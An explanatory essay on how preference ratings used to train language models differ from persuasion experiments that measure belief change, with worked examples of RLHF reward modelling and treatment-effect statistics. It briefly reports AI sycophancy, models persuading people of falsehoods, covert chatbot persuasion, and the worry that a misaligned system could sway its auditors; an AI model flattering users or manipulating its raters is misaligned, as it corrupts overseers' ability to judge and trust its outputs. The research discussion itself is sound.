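# Approving an AI response and believing it: what preference ratings and persuasion experiments each measure

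## Approval and adoption: two different effects of a response

Developers of large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to a prompt, ask people which of two responses is better and train their models on the answers. Researchers on AI persuasion ask people for their opinion on a topic before and after an exchange with a model, to see whether it changes. Developers therefore collect judgements about the text, while persuasion researchers collect judgements about the world, such as whether a claim is true or a policy is a good idea. People can admire an argument without being convinced by it, or accept an unwelcome fact from a response they dislike.

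### Preference training and persuasion experiments

Developers train a language model on human preferences late in its development, after it has learned to predict text from a very large collection and can continue any prompt in many ways, good and bad. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which produces a preference label. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels so that it can score responses no person has read. Finally, they adjust the original model until its responses score higher. This procedure, described in *SEAL* by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Alignment Tampering* calls RLHF the standard method of aligning models with human preferences, but identifies a core limitation: a comparison shows which response is better but not why.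 The rater may have chosen a response because they believed it, enjoyed it or found it shorter.

A persuasion experiment starts from the participant's own opinion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants how far they agreed with a UK policy stance, on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked again after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader that typically lasted 14 minutes. Other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' later answers, which excludes changes that would have happened anyway. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest such study so far, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts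 Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested persuasion without a conversation, giving 7,996 readers single paragraphs on political propositions, plus an off-topic one (on coral reefs or lighthouses, for example) as the control.

### Four combinations

Approval is the judgement that a response is good, or better than another response. Adoption is coming to believe a claim in a response, or believing it more firmly, because of the response. A preference label records approval. Persuasion experiments test for adoption or for a related effect, a change in attitude (how far a person favours or opposes something, such as a policy). Some researchers also include behaviour. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, for example, defines persuasion as a model's capability to convince users to adopt beliefs or take actions. This definition does not depend on whether the users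 liked the message.

Another difference is that a reader approves of a response as a whole but adopts its claims individually. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation when their length and speed were not limited, and a participant could adopt five of them and ignore the rest. A poem or a working piece of code may make no significant claims, so a reader can approve of it without adopting anything.

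For a response with one main claim, approval and adoption give four combinations:

| | The reader comes to believe the claim | The reader does not come to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The reader prefers the response** | A traveller asks whether one hour is enough to change planes at a large airport. The response advises two and explains why. The traveller likes it best and now thinks one hour too short. | A student who opposes abolishing exams asks for an essay in favour of it, to prepare for a debate. She picks the better written of two essays and opposes abolition as firmly as before. |
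| **The reader prefers another response** | A shop owner shows a model his business plan. One response tells him flatly that he forgot to include tax and will lose money. He checks, sees that it is right, and still marks the gentler response as better. | A gardener gets a rambling answer with advice that she knows would kill her roses. She believes none of it and prefers the other answer. |

The student's case is common, since people often ask models for advertisements, cover letters and the other side's best arguments. The blunt reply's content convinces the shop owner, but its manner puts him off, or perhaps he just dislikes the news. His preference is also relative, so he may think the blunt reply is good and the gentle one a little better.

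Some evidence suggests that people judge the appeal of advice separately from its accuracy. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received help either from AI advisers or as plain hints. They judged the advisers more persuasive and more likeable than the hints, but also more likely to be mistaken. These are average ratings of a source of advice, so they do not show that any one person preferred a response while disbelieving it. They do count against assuming that a favourable rating means people think the advice is accurate.

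### Belief level and belief change

"The reader believes the response" can refer to belief level or belief change, and the table depends on this distinction. Belief level is how likely a person thinks a claim is at a given moment, from 0 to 100. Belief change is the level after reading the response minus the level before.

Suppose a response states that nobody could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye. Three people rate their belief in the claim from 0 to 100 before and after reading the response. An astronomy teacher stays at 95. Her neighbour goes from 20 to 60, and the neighbour's father, who has repeated the opposite for decades, goes from 5 to 30. The teacher ranks first by final rating but last by change, because she already believed the claim and adopted nothing from the response. The father still thinks the claim is probably false, even though the response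 raised his rating by 25 points.

A response that repeats what its readers already think can earn high ratings without changing their beliefs. Much of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant, fits this description.

It also matters for persuasion results, because someone near the top of a scale has little room to rise. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. They note that lack of room may explain part of the difference. A small shift among people who already agreed is therefore weak evidence that they found the conversation unconvincing. Counting converts, on the other hand, can miss large shifts among people who started out opposed. Of the participants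 who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The other 52% include anyone who, like the neighbour's father, moved a good way but stayed on the same side.

Belief change is the difference between a participant's answers before and after reading a response, whereas adoption means that the response caused that difference. A participant who answers 50 and then 55 may have thought the question over, or moved the slider carelessly. Experimenters therefore compare groups to estimate the average effect of a response, since they cannot directly observe that it changed a particular person's mind.

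### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

A distinction from philosophy helps answer whether someone can sincerely approve of a response without believing what it says. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen contrasted belief with acceptance, a different attitude that often goes by the same name. For Cohen, someone who believes a claim is disposed to feel that it is true when considering the matter, while someone who accepts a claim follows a policy of using it as a premise in deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. Belief comes in degrees, from an inkling to certainty, while acceptance is all or nothing.

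Unlike belief, acceptance is also voluntary. William Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, remarks that he cannot decide to believe that the Blue Jays will win the pennant. In his example of acceptance, the captain of an American football defence thinks the most likely next play is a run up the middle. He isn't sure, since nobody can predict a quarterback exactly, but he has to line up his players somehow, so he reasons from the premise that the run is coming.

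Acceptance can be limited to a particular context. *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* (Soter) describes a lawyer who believes, on the evidence, that her client is guilty but accepts his innocence while trying the case. She need not go on accepting it at brunch with friends. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that this is not unreasonable, because practical pressures can justify accepting a claim in one context but not in another.

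Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. Raters are in much the same position as jurors, because they have to follow instructions and reach a decision from limited material. A juror who feels sure the defendant did it can still vote to acquit because the prosecution has not met its standard of proof. Likewise, a rater who rejects an essay's thesis can still mark the essay as the better one because it does what the user asked.

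Approving a response therefore requires acceptance, but not belief in its claims. For the student's debate essay, the rater accepts for the length of the task that the essay should argue for abolishing exams, and judges how well each one does so. The same distinction applies to factual questions, though less obviously. Suppose a rater must choose the more accurate of two answers about the date of an obscure treaty and cannot check either. She gives answer A a 40% chance of being right and answer B 20%. She marks A, accepting it for the purposes of the label even though she thinks it is probably wrong. The label records her choice but not how confident she was in it.

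Belief still limits what a person can accept, however. Alston's captain could not have accepted that the quarterback would turn and run in the opposite direction, because what he knew about the game ruled it out. *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True* goes further and argues that acceptance, though distinct from belief, is based on it. The treaty rater chose A because she found it more probable than B. A rater's beliefs largely determine what she can accept when the instructions put accuracy first, but much less so when the task is to argue an assigned position.

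Participants in persuasion experiments might also accept a claim without believing it. Someone whose agreement with a policy rises from 40 to 55 may have come to feel that the policy is right, or may be going along with a well-made case during the session. In both cases the person reasons and answers as if the claim were true. Measuring agreement again later gives some help in distinguishing the two, since belief normally outlasts the session. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with the model GPT-4o remained. In the 2026 experiments the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That seems right for the part that lasted,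 but the part that faded could have been either real belief that people later lost or acceptance without belief.

### From persuasive models to uninformative ratings

The difference between approval and adoption bears on a worry about how developers train models. In the 2026 experiments, AI systems shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Accuracy seems to have mattered little, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

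Findings like these make it easy to conclude that human ratings will stop being evidence of quality. Raters are people, so a model that can convince people of falsehoods can convince raters, who will then reward those falsehoods. *What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion* argues that training is already optimising models to be persuasive, and astonishingly fast. One danger that Hackenburg and colleagues list is that a misaligned system could sway the people who audit it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that clever rhetoric is not necessary, because evaluators who think a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

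The argument from adoption to approval assumes that readers who come to believe a claim will, for that reason, rate the response that made it more highly. This makes sense for the treaty question. If a fluent answer convinces a rater of the wrong date, and she has been instructed to reward accuracy, she will reward the wrong date. It is hard to see why the assumption would hold for the debate essay, since the student's rating never depended on whether the essay persuaded her. In the shop owner's case, the effect is reversed. He chose the gentle reply even though the blunt one persuaded him, so a model trained on his label would learn to write less like the reply that changed his mind.

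## What a persuasion experiment records

To test whether people approve of the responses that persuade them, researchers must measure persuasion separately from approval. A persuasion experiment does this fairly well because its main questions are about a claim or policy, and participants can answer them without judging the message.

### The procedure

Experimenters first ask each participant about a claim or policy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The answer records a level of belief if the question is about a claim, or an attitude if it is about a policy. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked three questions about each policy stance and averaged the answers, so one careless answer counted for less.

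A computer then assigns participants at random to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group reads the persuasive message or talks to the persuader, while the control group does something unrelated. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an AI that helps people reflect before a group discussion, and its control group watched an irrelevant video. Both groups then answer the original question again.

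Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their initial opinions, so a later difference between them should come from the message. Without a control group, experimenters can mistake other changes for persuasion. Suppose they recruit only people who rated a conspiracy theory above 80. Some of those people will have rated it higher than they usually would, and will rate it lower next time whatever they read in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) checked for it in their experiments on reducing conspiracy beliefs through AI dialogues.

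The second question repeats one that participants answered before seeing the message, so it cannot be about the message. The control group also answers it, without ever seeing the message. Enjoying the message doesn't guarantee that a participant's answer will change, and someone who found the AI smug and long-winded can still move from 50 to 70.

Approval can still affect the result indirectly. Participants who liked their partner may move the slider a little out of politeness. Participants who disliked the conversation may quit before the second question, and those who remain will look easier to persuade than the full group was. Between 3.5% and 5% of participants in each of the 2026 experiments gave no final answer. In two of the four experiments, people talking to human persuaders dropped out more often than the others. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the AI's lead under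 unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and the lead stayed above zero.

### Calculating the effect

The simplest quantity is the change in one participant's answer:

$$\text{change}_i = Y_i^{\text{after}} - Y_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the answer of participant $i$. The effect of the message on that participant is a different quantity. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, write it as

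$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

where $Y_i(1)$ is the attitude the person would express after receiving the information and $Y_i(0)$ is the attitude the same person would express without it. Nobody can observe both. Researchers can, however, estimate the average of $\tau_i$ over everyone, called the average treatment effect or ATE. If $m$ of the $N$ participants receive the message, the estimate is the treatment group's mean answer minus the control group's:

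$$\widehat{\text{ATE}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{treatment}} Y_i^{\text{after}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N-m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{control}} Y_i^{\text{after}}$$

Suppose eight residents of a town rate their support for banning cars from the high street. Four then read an AI's argument for the ban, and the other four read about lighthouses.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the argument** | 20, 40, 50, 70 | 35, 50, 55, 80 | +15, +10, +5, +10 |
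| Mean | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| **Read about lighthouses** | 25, 35, 55, 65 | 30, 33, 60, 69 | +5, −2, +5, +4 |
| Mean | 45 | 48 | +3 |

Readers of the argument moved by 10 points on average, but the lighthouse group moved by 3 without any argument, so the estimated effect is 7 points. This equals the difference between the final averages, 55 − 48, because both groups started from the same average. When they don't, researchers can compare the average changes instead, or adjust the final answers for the initial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for each participant's initial attitude, the policy issue and the number of conversations the person had already had. Adjusting for initial attitudes also makes the estimate more precise, because much of the spread in final answers was there from the start. With only four people in each group, a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance, which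 is one reason these experiments recruit thousands of people.

Seven points on one scale may not mean the same as seven on another, so researchers often report a standardised effect. The usual one is Cohen's $d$, which *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* defines as the difference between two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,s_T^2 + (N-m-1)\,s_C^2}{N-2}}$$

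The standard deviation, $s$, is roughly how far a typical answer lies from its group's mean. In the example it is 18.7 for the treatment group and 19.4 for the control group, which gives a pooled value of 19.1. $d$ is then 7 / 19.1, or about 0.37. If the town were more divided and the pooled standard deviation were 35, the same 7-point difference would give a $d$ of 0.2.

### Changing sides and changing strength

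The same average effect can come from a few people changing sides or from many becoming slightly more or less sure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 participants that separated the two. Each participant rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider, read an AI response to each, and rated it again. Participants could not leave the slider at 50, so they had to take a side.

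For the analysis, Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from each rating, so that positive numbers mean the participant leans towards the statement and negative numbers mean the participant leans against it. They call the initial rating $x_i$ and the later one $x_p$. The AI's stance, $a$, is 1 if it supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. The two measures are:

$$\text{switch} = \mathbf{1}[\,x_i\,x_p < 0\,], \qquad\qquad \text{shift} = a\,(x_p - x_i)$$

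Belief switch is 1 when the two ratings fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, which makes their product negative, and 0 otherwise. Belief shift is the distance the participant moved towards the AI's stance, and is negative for movement away from it. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 on the original slider after reading a supportive response has switched with a shift of only 10, while someone who goes from 95 to 55 after an opposing response has shifted by 40 without switching.

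Compared with hedged responses, very assertive ones produced larger average shifts (13.2 points against 10.6) but no detectable increase in switching. Responses in a neutral tone increased both, with an average shift of 15.6 points. An experimenter who counted only switches would therefore have missed the effect of assertive wording.

Wu and colleagues also sorted every pair of ratings into five categories, once using the stance the AI actually took and once using the stance the participant thought it took. They had asked participants about the AI's stance after each response.

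| Category | What the participant did | Share, by the AI's actual stance | Share, by the stance the participant perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Disagreed with the AI, then came over to its side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | Agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Weakening | Disagreed with the AI and became less sure, without changing sides | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unchanged | Gave the same rating twice | 22.1% | about 22% |
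| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's stance | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Participants seem to have moved against the AI's stance in 19.3% of trials, partly because they misread that stance in 9.8% of trials. They moved against it in 75% of the trials where they misread it, compared with 13% of the others. Measured against the stance participants perceived, the 19.3% falls to 12.2%, so misreading accounts for more than a third of these cases. A participant who wrongly thinks the AI has called a claim false, and then lowers her belief in it, has been persuaded by something that was not in the response, so her change of mind is not adoption of the AI's stance.

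The remaining deviations are harder to interpret. Hedged responses made up a third of the trials but preceded 39% of all deviations, so some participants may have taken the AI's uncertainty as a reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues had no control group that rated the statements twice without reading a response, so they could not estimate how many deviations would have occurred anyway. Part of the average shifts they measured, 15.4 points for factual claims and 10.9 for opinions, might also have happened without the AI.

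### Why researchers do not simply ask people whether they were persuaded

Asking people whether a message changed their minds is much cheaper than running an experiment, and pollsters often do it. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said "more likely." Graham and Coppock think these voters probably meant that they supported Moore anyway. This is an example of response substitution, in which people answer a question other than the one they were asked, in this case by reporting their attitude instead of how much it changed.

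Graham and Coppock compared such answers with the results of a randomised experiment. They used a real accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, participants read a description of Cornish with or without the accusation, then rated how likely they were to support him on a seven-point scale. The accusation had almost no effect on Democrats (0.02 points) and lowered support among Republicans by 2.01 points. A pollster who took the direct answers at face value would have concluded that Cornish had lost support among Democrats, when the loss was among Republicans.

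As evidence for response substitution, Graham and Coppock found that when they asked people for their current attitude first, the share who then reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. They recommend asking people for their current attitude and then for the attitude they would have had without the information. This works better, but people still guess wrong. In the Cornish case, their answers implied a drop of 1.07 points among Republicans, about half the real drop, and a drop of 0.49 points among Democrats that the experiment did not find. According to the *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the recommended format got it wrong in 3.

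Wu and colleagues asked participants how much each response had influenced them. Other things being equal, people who thought the AI agreed with them reported about 4 points more influence, on a scale of 100, than people who thought it disagreed. Yet their beliefs moved about 25 points less towards the AI's stance. They had less room to move, but this does not explain why they reported more influence. They may have been reporting agreement instead. If so, asking people how much a response persuaded them measures something closer to approval of the response than to adoption of its view.

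### How large the effects are

Across their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes 13.9 points more than the control conversation did. Members of the public paid to act as persuaders managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite debaters 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Earlier systems did less well. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 in which AI and human persuaders were about equal on average.

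Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss the topic, while people using a chatbot for other things have not. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. These figures are changes in the share of people choosing a side, so they are not comparable with the 13.9 points on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale.

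Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. This fits Tadepalli's argument a week earlier that there is no evidence of AI persuasion on a comparable scale outside research settings. The covert result, though, is harder to interpret as evidence about adoption. It averages over everyone in the group, including any who seldom or never raised the policy and so read few arguments about it. A small average could mean that the arguments failed to convince the people who read them, or that few people read them. The open conversation is better evidence of what happens when someone reads the arguments.

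### Truth, usefulness and time

An effect on attitudes or beliefs shows how far people moved towards a position, whether or not the position is true. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, the AI was always right, so participants who moved towards its answer became more accurate. The share of answers on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. The formula for belief shift would have given the same score to an equal move towards a false answer. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the researchers told the AI to defend an assigned answer whether or not it was correct, and allowed it to lie. A large effect there could mean that the AI had moved people a long way towards false answers.

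The effect also doesn't show whether the text was well written or useful to the reader. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments averaged 294 words per reply, while the elite debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The extra text evidently helped to persuade people, but the change in their attitudes cannot show whether they found it informative or tiresome. To learn that, researchers also have to ask for ratings, as Hackenburg and colleagues and some others did. The same limits would apply to a reward model trained on belief change, which would be similar to the reward modelling that Hackenburg and colleagues tested on persuasive AI in 2025.

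Most experiments also ask the second question in the same session, so they record what people think within minutes of the message. The effects can fade later. In the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, among participants who returned after five to ten months, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems' lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of either.

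## What a preference label records and how it becomes a reward

Developers combine thousands of preference labels into a reward signal, which is the score a model is trained to increase. This signal omits most of what the raters were thinking.

### From the rater's screen to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process in detail for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. A rater saw a user's prompt and a response, rated the response's quality from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. One question was whether the response expressed an opinion, but raters did not have to say whether they shared it. They then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, which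 gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine, and trained the reward model on those pairs.

Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Response A says that studies have found no link and explains that the noise comes from gas in the joint fluid. Response B says "probably not" and suggests asking a doctor. The rater picks A.

To learn from this choice, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If $r(x, A)$ is the score of response A to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

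$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. If the untrained reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, which gives A a 69% chance of being preferred.

Training then reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the rater actually chose. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one pair is

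$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Because the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If she had chosen B, it would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the chosen response a lower probability. If a step moves each score by half the probability the model gave to the rejected response, A rises to 1.36 and B falls to 0.25, which raises A's predicted chance of being chosen to 75%. If 100 raters judged this pair and 80 chose A, the loss over all their labels would be lowest when A's score was higher than B's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

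Training adjusts a large neural network rather than the two scores directly, so what the model learns from one pair also affects its scores for other text, which lets it score new responses. If it gives a new response C a score of 2.0 when A has 1.4, it predicts that 65% of raters would choose C over A, even though nobody has compared them. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose labels were not used in training. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of these raters' choices, close to the 72.6% rate at which raters agreed with one another.

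Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. For InstructGPT, they subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started with:

$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was at the start and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23. The penalty makes the model less likely to produce odd text that scores well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like it.

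### What the labels leave out

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding any amount $c(x)$ to both makes no difference:

$$\big[r(x,A)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,B)+c(x)\big] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 fit the labels as well as 101.2 and 100.4. The added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt, because raters never compare a response about knuckles with, say, a wedding speech. If the knuckle response scores 3 and the speech scores 1, that isn't evidence that raters liked the knuckle response more. Both responses about knuckles could also be very bad, whatever their scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of their model's scores so that responses written by their contractors averaged zero, but this only sets the scale's zero point. The problem does little harm to training, since adding the same amount to every response to a prompt doesn't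 change which is best. It matters more to anyone who reads a score as a measure of how good people think a response is.

The size of a reward difference reflects how often raters choose a response, and is a poor measure of how strongly they feel. If 80% of raters find A very slightly better and the other 20% strongly dislike it, A's reward is still higher by 1.39.

A preference label doesn't record what the rater believes. Suppose three raters all choose response A, which says that cracking knuckles doesn't cause arthritis. The first thought it probably did and now thinks it probably doesn't. The second is a rheumatologist who learned nothing new. The third still believes her grandmother's warning that it does, but thinks A is better written. All three produce the same record, consisting of the prompt, the two responses and the choice, so they have the same effect on the reward model. Even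 a better training method could not recover the differences in belief from these records. Developers would need separate evidence of how choices relate to beliefs.

Responses to many prompts contain few views that a rater could adopt. Of the OpenAI customer prompts that raters used for the comparisons, 45.6% asked the model to generate text such as a story, and 12.4% were open questions. Only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content.

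### What developers tell raters to judge

The written instructions for the InstructGPT raters changed during the project. When raters labelled training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A rater labelling training data could therefore follow her instructions and still choose the response she thought less accurate.

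The published excerpts, which come from the final evaluations, define a helpful response as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task, for instance by using clear language and not rambling. A truthful response contains accurate information and doesn't mislead, which includes correcting a false premise in the question. Even in these evaluations, raters were to prefer a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases they were to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is almost entirely a question about approval.

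More recent documents often put the criteria into a rubric, a written list of things that a good response should do. For example, in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models judge legal answers, legal annotators first write a rubric from a reference answer, the requirements of the task and their knowledge of the law. Fixed rules or an AI model then score the responses, and the researchers select pairs with a clear gap in score. An annotator checks each pair against the rubric, and the researchers keep it only if the annotator agrees that the higher-scoring response is better. This leaves much less room for personal taste than asking which response someone would rather receive. However, this procedure was designed for a benchmark, and developers may give quite different instructions to the raters who label their training data.

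Helpfulness is still a common target. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a model from Nvidia, describes an AI grader that analyzes the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu, divides the aims of general training into basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality.

Raters can interpret a word like "helpful" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. In psychological testing, these are different constructs, where a construct is what a measurement is meant to capture. Asking the raters again would not expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

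Other raters are inconsistent because they have no settled opinion to report. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters whose answers varied most from a set of ratings of how harmful content was, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These ratings were on contested questions of value, where people are less likely to have firm opinions. They accept that many ordinary comparisons, where one response is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

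### Where rewards come from in 2026

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model entirely on human comparisons. Developers now combine such comparisons with other sources, and for some tasks they no longer need anyone's opinion, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on these automatically checked tasks as the main stage of the model's reinforcement learning. A software engineering stage follows, then one that uses human feedback to improve how well the model follows instructions and how pleasant it is to deal with.

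Many requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, recent work has turned to rubrics, with an AI model judging whether a response meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining the judgements. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable, and $g_k$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't:

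$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric for the knuckle question might give a weight of 5 to answering correctly, 2 to explaining the noise, and −1 to sending the user to a doctor unnecessarily. Response A gets (5 + 2 + 1)/8, or 1. Response B, if the grader accepts "probably not" as correct, gets 5/8, or 0.63. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed scale, on which 1 means that the response met every criterion. But it is still a judgement of the text, and the formula doesn't include what anyone believes about arthritis.

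The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in this direction among the developers discussed here. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports abandoning the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. DeepSeek instead uses rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in writing before scoring. The same network writes the responses and judges them. DeepSeek says this works with only a minimal set of human annotations.

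Others still train the grader on human comparisons. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, its own collection of human preferences, along with synthetic safety data and votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses the same mixture. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes automatic checks for logic and code, a rubric-guided AI grader for research reports, and, for other open-ended tasks, a generative reward model trained on pairs of responses. That reward model's loss is similar to the one above.

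Human comparisons and rubrics can also feed into the same score. In October 2026, Nvidia reported in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) that it had collected new preference data to train a model specialised in chat. The grader compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model, and the reward is the average of its scores on separate rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), human comparisons are used to train an AI model that writes the rubrics. The model is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Those choices therefore affect every later score, though no human compares the new reports. GLM-5's developers add responses written by human experts as examples of good style.

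Developers disclose these ingredients more readily than their proportions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives a ratio of nine parts rubric score to one part automatic check, but for a model that predicts how software environments will respond, which is a very different task from a chat assistant's. Any industry-wide percentage for human comparisons would be a guess. The published reports suggest that the share of human comparisons has fallen since 2022 and that they now matter most for helpfulness and manner, where automatic checks are of little use. The general-purpose models among these examples all have openly released weights, and the companies behind the strongest closed models may use a different mix.

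### Rival models of a preference

The Bradley-Terry formula is one of several theories of how people choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a variation that allows some raters to be more reliable than others. It multiplies the difference in scores by a number $\beta_j$ for each rater $j$. If the difference is 0.8, a rater with a $\beta_j$ of 2 would choose the higher-scoring response 83% of the time, while a rater with a $\beta_j$ of 0.25 would choose it 55% of the time. So when the first rater chooses the lower-scoring response, it is much stronger evidence that the scores are wrong than when the second rater does.

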